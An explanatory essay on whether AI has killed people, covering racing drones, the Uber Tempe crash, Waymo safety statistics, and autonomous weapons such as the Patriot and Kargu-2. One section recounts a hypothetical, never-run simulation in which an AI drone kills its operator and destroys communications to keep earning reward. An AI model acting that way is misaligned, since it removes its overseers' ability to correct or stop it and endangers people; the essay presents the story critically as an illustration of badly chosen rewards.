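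The program is tiny, though, and Bahnam and colleagues think it could control "even the smallest and cheapest robots". It grew out of earlier work on landing spacecraft, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces the idea to one of its labs only a few years before the race. The sceptics' "enormous engineering effort" was nine authors' work on top of earlier research, at least for a machine that flies quickly through gates, whereas the F-16 took an air force, several contractors and a one-of-a-kind aircraft.

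A human, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship, in January 2026. He beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi by five races to four, which is too close to say which side was better. In the deciding race the drone clipped a gate and failed to recover, according to DroneDJ (2026). Autonomous drones had become faster, and Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* gives the best autonomous lap as 12.032 seconds, with Delft second at 12.832.

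### The drone that never killed its operator

*AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) calls the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war, referring to the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The Bunkers are interpreting a real race, and their comparison has some basis. Soldiers already steer small drones into targets by remote control, and Bahnam and colleagues themselves write that such fast flight suggests military uses, although they hope the main uses will be civilian.

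A story about an AI-controlled drone killing its human operator in a simulation was only a thought experiment, according to Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a conference in London in May 2023, and he seemed to be describing a real simulation. The drone had orders to destroy missile sites, and when its operator kept interfering, it killed the operator and cut the communications system. The story spread quickly, and many people, including reporters, believed it. Hamilton then explained that nobody had ever run the simulation.

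The story was easy to believe because Hamilton's job was to test military AI, and the Air Force really had let AI fly a fighter five months earlier. It also illustrates a real problem with reinforcement learning. A program trained this way learns to do whatever earns it reward, so if only destroyed missile sites count, it may learn to get rid of anything that stops it from destroying them. Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible" after his correction.

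Even if the simulation had been run, it would have shown less than the headlines implied. Programmers would have had to put an operator in the simulated world, let the drone attack that operator, and choose a reward that increased when it did so. The result would have been a warning about badly chosen rewards. But no such simulation was run, and one officer's opinion about what might happen reached the public as a report of a real test. AlphaDogfight, by contrast, produced a score that others could examine.

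### What a prepared course and a test range leave out

DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, describes the Abu Dhabi track as "non-controlled", in contrast to Zurich's laboratory. The track lacked the laboratory's measuring equipment, but the organisers tightly controlled it in other ways. The gates stood still, had a standard shape and size, and appeared on a map that the Delft team had loaded into the drone. Bahnam and colleagues say that their system relies heavily on the gates' rectangular shape, while human pilots adapt to other shapes without practice. The system also couldn't detect other aircraft. In a race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and finished third.

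In the AI Grand Prix, a contest organised by the weapons company Anduril, some teams that had done well in simulation crashed or flew slowly on a real course they had no exact map of. The contest signed up 3,000 teams to write software for identical drones, and 15 got through two virtual rounds to a real semi-final in California, where nobody knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that a team from Kazakhstan launched its drone at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team had its drone find one gate, creep through it and only then look for the next, which one of the team's founders compared to a robot vacuum cleaner working its way round a flat. The Czech team wrecked or disabled two of its four drones and still came ninth.

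Tests on military ranges have similar limits. By 2025, the X-62A had not faced contested environments or uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. The April 2026 tests added a real sensor, but the published accounts don't mention jamming or a target that tried to escape. Simulation research is also narrow, since most work on air combat beyond visual range still pits one aircraft against another. When James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's program, announced the converted F-16s, he said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of real war.

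An attacker who doesn't care whom a drone hits would not need it to fly through a gap 1.5 metres wide at 100 kilometres an hour, and could accept losing half of a batch of cheap drones. But the drones would still have to find something to hit in a place that nobody had mapped or marked for them, possibly while somebody jammed or shot at them. The races give little evidence about whether they could, because the racing software only had to recognise gates.

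Afina (2020), in *Rage Against the Algorithm*, pointed out after AlphaDogfight that the contest had tested whether a program could control a plane and counter an opponent, but not whether it could keep its attacks within the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the harm to bystanders against the military gain, and call off an attack if necessary. Six years later, the published accounts of these flights don't report a test in which the AI had to tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

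## Driverless cars and industrial robots: deaths nobody intended

The jets and racing drones in those trials hurt nobody, but working machines have been killing people by accident for decades. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes the 1979 death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant. A robot was running too slowly, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to speed things up. The one-ton robot hit him in the head and killed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found his body for another 30 minutes.

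Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched a federal census of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". He confirmed 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years. In 34 of them the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor.

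The count could be too high or too low. Layne's rules would include a worker who fell while repairing a robot, but his search would miss a death if the written description didn't mention a robot. Early records were also incomplete. CDC (1985), a bulletin from the federal public health agency, described a later accident, involving a robot and a fixed pole, as the first documented robot death in the country.

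Hardly any of this involved AI. Most of the machines appear to have been traditional industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements inside a cage. Murashov and co-authors note that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. Schneier and Ottenheimer repeat a legal scholar's claim that the Kawasaki robot that killed Kenji Urada in 1981 had worked out that pushing him into another machine was the most efficient way to remove a threat. This claim is very hard to believe of a factory robot from that period.

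Today's deaths involving AI differ from these accidents in one important way, although Schneier and Ottenheimer also argue that there is no difference. A factory can cage its robot and make workers cut the power before they go in, which Layne still considers the most effective protection against traditional robots. A driverless car on a public road can't be caged, so it has to recognise people, and it can kill someone if it misidentifies them.

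### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was doing about 44 miles an hour, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

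| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
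| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; software starts a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Wait ends; software sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car's radar detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, tracked her from then on, but the software repeatedly misclassified her. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Detecting motion requires at least two positions, so after each change the software treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to estimate her direction, it assumed that a vehicle or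 bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, but Herzberg was walking across it.

The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from their movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

In an emergency, the software also delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software didn't warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, Uber had programmed the car to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the crash less severe, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

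The software's earlier confusion contributed more to the crash than the much-discussed one-second wait. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop, but it had only about 22 left when the software detected an emergency. Braking at once would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to roughly 30, which might have saved Herzberg's life but wouldn't have prevented the crash.

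The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her walk across the road with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

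The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

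The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, including the company's failure to plan for drivers who stop paying attention because the automation usually works. An AI system steered the car that killed Herzberg and misjudged where she was going. But people had disabled one safeguard and neglected another, so her death is weak evidence of how often such software kills when nobody is relying on a distracted person to catch its mistakes.

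Uber then changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and braked hard even when it couldn't avoid a crash. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber hadn't found the fault earlier, although its test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

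### The safety records of Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its figures imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 or so expected from human drivers over the same distance. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers.

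The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones, so a car could beat this average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver, although a 95 percent reduction makes that less likely. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, a limitation analysts raised in Quartz (2026).

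Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and other researchers can download the data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently checked Waymo's safety record in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so they read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo, but the result also favours the driverless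 cars.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for those years. The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes involving Waymos since then, through August 2026, and says the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. A law firm is a weak source for this, but Reyes Law advertises to crash victims and has little reason to go easy on Waymo. The first crash was a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025, and the second was in Tempe that September. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

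Police in the Phoenix area blamed Waymo's car in 13 percent of 71 documented crashes, or about nine, according to Boing Boing (2025). Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious errors by other drivers.

Tesla's record is much harder to judge. Schneier and Ottenheimer wrote in September 2023 that official reports had implicated its Autopilot software in more than 40 deaths since 2016. That count is now three years old and may include crashes the software didn't cause. They also give no mileage or comparison group. Forty deaths would match the average death rate on American roads if Autopilot had driven about 3.3 billion miles.

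Even with the mileage, comparing Autopilot with Waymo would be unfair. Autopilot requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so its record depends on the driver as well as the software. Drivers also use it heavily on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. No national rule requires companies to report how far their automated cars drive, and Teoh and colleagues limited their comparison to Waymo because it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

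### How many miles it takes

Deaths are so rare per mile that even Waymo's record can't settle whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Crashes on American roads kill roughly 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose that a driverless car is exactly that dangerous, and call the rate r. If deaths happen independently of each other, the chance of driving m miles without one is

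P(no deaths) = e^(−r × m)

To be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than average, its makers need a distance so long that an average car would have only a 5 percent chance of covering it without a death. That happens when r × m is about 3, so

m = 3 / r = 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

The required mileage depends somewhat on the year. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died in road crashes in 2018. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate was about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the requirement from 250 million miles to roughly 260 million. Driving 250 million miles on the Tempe test route, an 11-mile loop, would take more than 22 million laps.

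That is also the best case, because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. Showing that a car is modestly safer than average takes even more driving. If its true death rate were 20 percent below average, a test would need roughly 5 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing the difference.

Waymo's 271 million miles are just past the first threshold, but whether they show that its cars are safer than average depends on which deaths count. If only deaths that a Waymo demonstrably caused count, the total is zero and the upper limit on its death rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the national figure. But the national figure includes every road death, whoever was at fault. Counting Waymo's deaths the same way adds one each from the San Francisco and Tempe crashes and raises the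 upper limit to about 2.3. The data would then fit a death rate nearly twice the average or one far below it. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads where Waymo has driven little or not at all. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. A new version could have a fault that the old ones didn't.

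Engineers can partly get around this problem by counting events that are more common than deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, so by the same formula about 14 million miles without one would be enough. Waymo has driven 19 times that distance, so its result for serious injuries is convincing, although its result for deaths is not. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But a simulator is least reliable for failures that its makers didn't think to include, as the racing drones showed.

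This explains why driverless cars have taken so long. In 2018, Uber's software could handle lanes, traffic lights and turns, but it couldn't cope with a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Getting a car to drive well on most trips is a small part of the work, and most of the rest goes into preventing failures that may occur once in millions of miles. Someone building a weapon who didn't care whom it hit could skip much of that work.

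### Deaths avoided

Supporters of driverless cars object that a death means little by itself, because people would also have died if humans had been driving. The NTSB told the Senate that the large majority of road deaths are directly linked to human error, such as driving drunk, distracted or tired. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

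This is a good argument for allowing the cars. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have already avoided about 55 crashes with serious injury or death, and it would be perverse to ban them over one fatal mistake. But the RAND result assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, which nobody can show from deaths alone when a company starts. Software also makes mistakes that people rarely make. Almost any driver who had been looking would have recognised Herzberg as a person.

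The number of deaths avoided also depends on which trips the cars replace. By Waymo's own figures, one mile of human driving leads to as many injury crashes as about five and a half miles in a Waymo, so a car that replaces a human driver could travel several times as far and still be involved in fewer injury crashes. But a ride that replaces a train journey may add risk from the first mile. Waymo therefore uses the wrong threshold when it argues that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80 percent.

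AI can still kill people by mistake, though, and could continue to do so even if driverless cars halved road deaths.

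## Weapons that already fire without a decision on each target

Unlike a driverless car that kills somebody, a weapon that does so may be working as its makers intended. Armies have for decades used weapons that attack without anyone choosing the particular target, and people who argue that lethal AI is already here often begin with them. These weapons differ greatly in what triggers them and in how much a person decides beforehand.

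### The 2015 exchange

On 28 July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter, also signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Two days later Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against such weapons, explained in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015) why he had changed his mind. He wrote that armies already had weapons of the kind the letter would ban, but also that "no robot can really kill without human intervention", and the two claims seem to contradict each other.

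Galliott's example for the first claim was the automatic gun that Australian warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for threats, assesses them and fires by itself. For the second claim, he counted everyone involved with the weapon, from its programmers to the commander and the government that chose to use it. The two claims are compatible because people are responsible for the gun's shots even though nobody approves each one.

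In that broad sense, though, no weapon has ever killed without human intervention, since even landmines kill only after someone lays them. Galliott's point is relevant to a court deciding whom to blame, but not to the question of whether a person looked at the target before the weapon fired.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had helped publish the letter, replied in The Conversation that Galliott's second claim was false. He pointed to the Samsung SGR-A1, a robot sentry gun on South Korea's border with North Korea. He wrote that in automatic mode it would identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly surrendered. Walsh used "human intervention" narrowly, to mean a person approving the shot. His example is weaker than he suggested, because a spokesman for the gun's maker had said in 2010 that it could not fire on people automatically, and Walsh gave no case in which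 one had shot anybody.

He replied that ship guns are defensive and that the letter covered only offensive weapons. But a sentry gun on a fortified border is also defensive, so his rule would exempt his own example of a killer robot. A few days later, Bishop and Parikka (2015) argued in *The autonomous killing systems of the future are already here* that the line between offence and defence is blurred, and that people can reprogram a system from one to the other fairly easily.

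Bishop and Parikka also claimed that drones have been able to select and fire on targets on their own since at least 2002. They linked this claim to a news story about an American drone that killed terrorism suspects, but in that strike, carried out by the CIA in Yemen, people flew the drone and chose the target. Writers on this side of the argument often count remotely piloted weapons as autonomous ones.

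### Landmines

Landmines are the simplest weapons that fire without a decision on each target. A footstep or a tug on a wire sets one off. The people who lay a mine decide where it goes and then usually leave, so nobody decides whether to harm the person who steps on it, perhaps decades later.

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to the annual count described in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84 percent were civilians, and half of those were children. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths. The count includes shells and bombs that failed to explode when used, so mines alone caused fewer casualties.

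These figures are of little use for judging AI, because a mine stays where someone put it, and people who know about a minefield can walk round it. Campaigners worry about autonomous drones because the drones would search for people.

Galliott and Walsh also disagreed about whether banning mines had worked. Galliott thought that UN bans were virtually useless and suggested asking anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid mine. Walsh replied that countries had destroyed more than 40 million mines under the 1997 treaty. The latest figures mostly support Walsh, because half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty. However, the ban seems to work best for countries that don't expect a war. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently pulled out because they feel threatened by Russia, and Ukraine has suspended its membership.

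### Guns and missiles that shoot at missiles

A missile skimming the sea may reach a ship within seconds of appearing on the ship's radar, which leaves no time for a person to check each target. Crews can therefore set Phalanx, the gun in Galliott's example, to fire at anything that looks like an attacking missile from its speed and course. They decide when to switch it to automatic and can switch it off. Galliott argued that nobody objects to these guns because ships use them far out at sea, against objects diving towards them, so the risk to civilians is "virtually nil".

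The risk to sailors and airmen is higher than that. During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on the American ship *El Paso* shot down a target drone and then fired at the falling wreckage. Some rounds hit the bridge of another ship, the *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane that was towing its target. Both crew members ejected safely, and an inquiry found that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

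The Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a worse record. Its crew can approve each launch themselves or let the system fire by itself at whatever its software classifies as a threat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots killed three allied airmen in two incidents. In the first, the software mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile heading towards the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and approved the launch, which killed both men in the Tornado.

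The second plane shot down, ten days later, was an American Navy Hornet. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). The battery's software showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles hit the Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

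If Scharre is right, a Patriot system killed a man without anyone telling it to fire, 17 years before the drone attacks in Libya that were reported as the first of their kind. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules, so whether it counts as AI depends on how broadly the term is defined. A person did approve the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, but the operators had little to go on except the software's classification, which was wrong.

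Lists of robot killings often include another accident, at a training ground in South Africa on 12 October 2007. During a live-fire exercise, an anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired a short burst along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. The gun could aim by radar and computer, and early press reports suggested a software fault, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The crew had loaded the gun to fire at something else, and no software seems to have picked out the soldiers as targets, so the accident is more like a factory robot crushing a worker than a weapon selecting whom to attack.

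Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, excludes missile defences from it for a better reason than Walsh's. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he calls them "autonomous but not lethal" because their targets are missiles, not people. This explains why a sentry gun is more worrying than a Phalanx, although both are defensive. When both work correctly, the sentry gun shoots a person and the Phalanx destroys an object with nobody inside.

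The Patriot deaths show, though, that "not lethal" is an overstatement. The distinction depends on what a weapon is supposed to hit, and the airmen died because the software misidentified its target.

### Drones that hunt for radar

The Harpy, the Israeli drone that searches for enemy radar, is harder to classify. Before launch, people choose the area it will patrol and the kinds of radar it should look for. When it detects radio waves from one of those radars, it can dive at the source without anyone's approval. Its successor, the Harop, also carries a camera, so an operator can pick a target or call off an attack.

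Russell said in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* that the Harop seemed to him "to cross the line" because it may be indiscriminate. He suggested that an enemy could put a radar in a crowded school and trick Israel into committing a war crime. This is hard to reconcile with his rule about missile defences, since a radar, like a missile, isn't a person. His objection here is about the people who might be near the target. A drone that homes in on a signal may be very good at recognising a military radar but unable to tell whether the radar is in a field or on the roof of a school.

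Radars have crews, so a Harpy that works as intended may well kill people. But the deaths people usually cite are a poor example of autonomy. In April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people, according to Armenian officials. A bus gives off no radar signal, so an operator almost certainly chose it through the camera.

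### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The most famous possible case of an autonomous killing involves the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. The claim comes from two paragraphs in a 548-page report by a United Nations panel of experts (2021). The paragraphs describe fighting in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish help, drove back Khalifa Haftar's army.

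According to the experts, drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. They list unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and other loitering munitions. Loitering munitions are expendable weapons that wait over an area and then dive on a target. The experts say the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and call this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

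This wording leaves open whether any Kargu-2 attacked by itself. The "or" allows for the possibility that larger drones with pilots on the ground carried out all the attacks. "Remotely engaged" also fits a weapon with an operator at least as well as one without. The sentence about programming describes what the drones could do, but the experts don't describe a case where one did it. Even a drone that needs no data link may only be following a target that its operator picked before the link dropped.

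The word "find" suggests more than that, but the experts don't explain how they knew or give a source for the sentence. For that part of the report as a whole, they list confidential military sources, UN mission reports, policy papers, their own analysis and commentary on social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the experts gathered most of their evidence from a distance, because the war and the pandemic made travel difficult. It's hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could have established that the drones were flying without an operator.

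The experts may not have thought the question very important. They were investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya, so they had to show that Turkish weapons were there, not how an operator had used a particular drone. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also notes how little technical detail the experts gave.

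The evidence that a Kargu-2 killed anyone is no better. The experts don't give a date, a place or a number of victims for any Kargu-2 attack. They do write of "significant casualties", but they mean that Haftar's side had lost a lot of its Pantsir systems, which are vehicles that shoot down aircraft. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports an argument by Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, that the phrase strongly implies deaths. People presumably died in some of the Pantsirs, and in the convoys too, but nothing in the two paragraphs connects a death to a Kargu-2.

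Kallenborn was more careful in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), where he said, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people," but added that it was certainly capable of it. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) and a report by the public radio station WRVO (2021) both note that the experts don't say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone. WRVO also said that nobody had previously reported an autonomous drone killing fighters in battle. Further accounts have since come from Ukraine.

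Other writers were less cautious. Russell writes in his essay that the Kargus "autonomously" hunted down retreating fighters, but the experts didn't use that word about the attacks. He also says that attacking soldiers in full retreat broke the laws of war. That is doubtful, because those laws generally protect soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, but not those who are only retreating.

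### What the manufacturer said

STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, according to The EurAsian Times. In June 2023, Russell told a House of Lords committee that Turkey's ambassador had called the story a slander at a meeting he attended in Geneva the month before, and had insisted that nobody had ever claimed the Kargu was autonomous. Russell had kept archived copies of the original advertisements, which described the drone as able to attack people autonomously using face recognition, according to the transcript in UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023).

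If Russell described the advertisements accurately, the ambassador was wrong about what STM had claimed. The advertisements could still be false, since STM had reason to exaggerate what the drone could do when selling it, just as it had reason to play this down when accused of a historic killing. The autonomous mode may also have existed without anyone in Libya using it. Kallenborn thought the only real question was whether one operator had decided to switch it on against people. Neither STM nor the UN experts have published anything that would settle this, such as a flight record.

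UNIDIR's article adds that even if the drones did find their own targets, somebody had programmed them to do so, which is a form of human control. Galliott's broad sense of human intervention also covers such programming. Better evidence from Libya could show whether a person approved each attack, but it couldn't settle how much advance programming should count as control.

### How the answer depends on the definition

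A government can truthfully say that autonomous weapons exist or that they don't, depending on its definition. In 2016, when the Harpy was already more than 20 years old, Michael Fallon, then Britain's defence secretary, wrote that fully autonomous systems "do not yet exist" and probably wouldn't for many years, if ever. He was replying to researchers who had asked him to consider a ban.

Fallon could say this because Britain called a machine "autonomous" only if it could understand a commander's "higher-level intent", meaning it could work out for itself what to do from a general aim. Russell explained to the committee that Britain called a weapon "automated" if it followed an identifiable set of rules. Under these definitions, a Harpy with a list of radar types would be automated, not autonomous.

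This has some merit, since hardly anyone would call a tripwire an artificial intelligence, and it makes sense to have different words for a trigger and for a machine that interprets orders. But Russell objected that Britain had defined the "empty set", so that its promise never to build autonomous weapons ruled out only weapons that might never exist. Fallon also did not say in his statement whether a person approves each attack, which is what most people want to know.

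China has used a different definition. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features: the weapons are lethal, no person controls them at any point in their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of the target or the circumstances, and they learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect. The second paper called weapons with these features "unacceptable".

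If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, almost no existing weapon qualifies. The closest match is the landmine, which has the first four but can't learn. A drone that hunted soldiers by itself would be acceptable as long as its operators could call it back. Few armies would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might kill their own troops, so China would give up very little by renouncing such weapons.

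The table applies four definitions to each weapon. Some answers are matters of judgement, because no definition was written with all four weapons in mind.

| Definition | Landmine | Phalanx on automatic | Harpy | Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: selects and attacks targets without further human action | Exempt from the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell: does so with people as the targets | Arguably | No | Unclear | Yes |
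| Britain in 2016: understands a commander's intent | No | No | No | Only if it can work from a general aim |
| China: has all five features | No, but has four | No | Probably not | No, if someone can stop it |

Russell told the committee that the American definition refers to "human targets", but the Pentagon's wording is only "targets". It therefore covers missile defences, which Russell's version would exclude. By the Pentagon's definition, autonomous weapons have been at sea for more than 40 years, and the claim that they "already exist" is true but not very alarming.

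Walsh thought that none of this mattered much to the case for a ban, because governments banned landmines after armies had laid millions of them, and blinding lasers after China and the United States had developed some. He was right that governments can ban weapons that already exist, but they have to agree on what they are banning. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a UN conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

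## Two reported drone attacks in Ukraine

In 2026, journalists reported two attacks in Ukraine in which drones allegedly picked their own targets and killed people. Ukraine carried out one near the eastern city of Bakhmut, and Russia carried out the other in the city of Zaporizhzhia. If the reports are right, both attacks were unusual, because people still fly most attack drones in this war by remote control and choose the targets themselves.

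### How much the drones do themselves

A typical small attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target. People also control the machines in some attacks that sound like robot warfare. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an assault near Dobropillya that killed a squad of five Russian soldiers without any Ukrainian troops nearby. Human operators controlled all five machines, three in the air and two on the ground.

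The enemy can jam the connection between pilot and drone, so many drones have *terminal guidance*, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains that the pilot picks an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the connection fails. The article compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The Pentagon would class such a drone as only semi-autonomous.

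The best published figures on hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar. She reports that drones succeed around 70 to 80 percent of the time with autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, and around 10 to 20 percent without it. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so some of her sources sell the technology. A success means only that the drone came down within a "reasonable radius", not that it hit a particular point on the target.

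The study's figures aren't quite consistent. According to the study, guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but a rise from 10 to 80 percent would be eightfold. The study also reports that one or two drones can often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine, which implies an original hit rate of about 12 percent if a single hit is enough.

The other available figure comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes and sells guidance modules. He told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent with his products, in preliminary results. Bondar told the same newspaper that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. The most skilled units may also get the newest drones first, which would make the guidance look better than it is. A large improvement is still believable, since jamming defeats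 so many ordinary drones, but nobody seems to have published the number of launches and hits behind these percentages.

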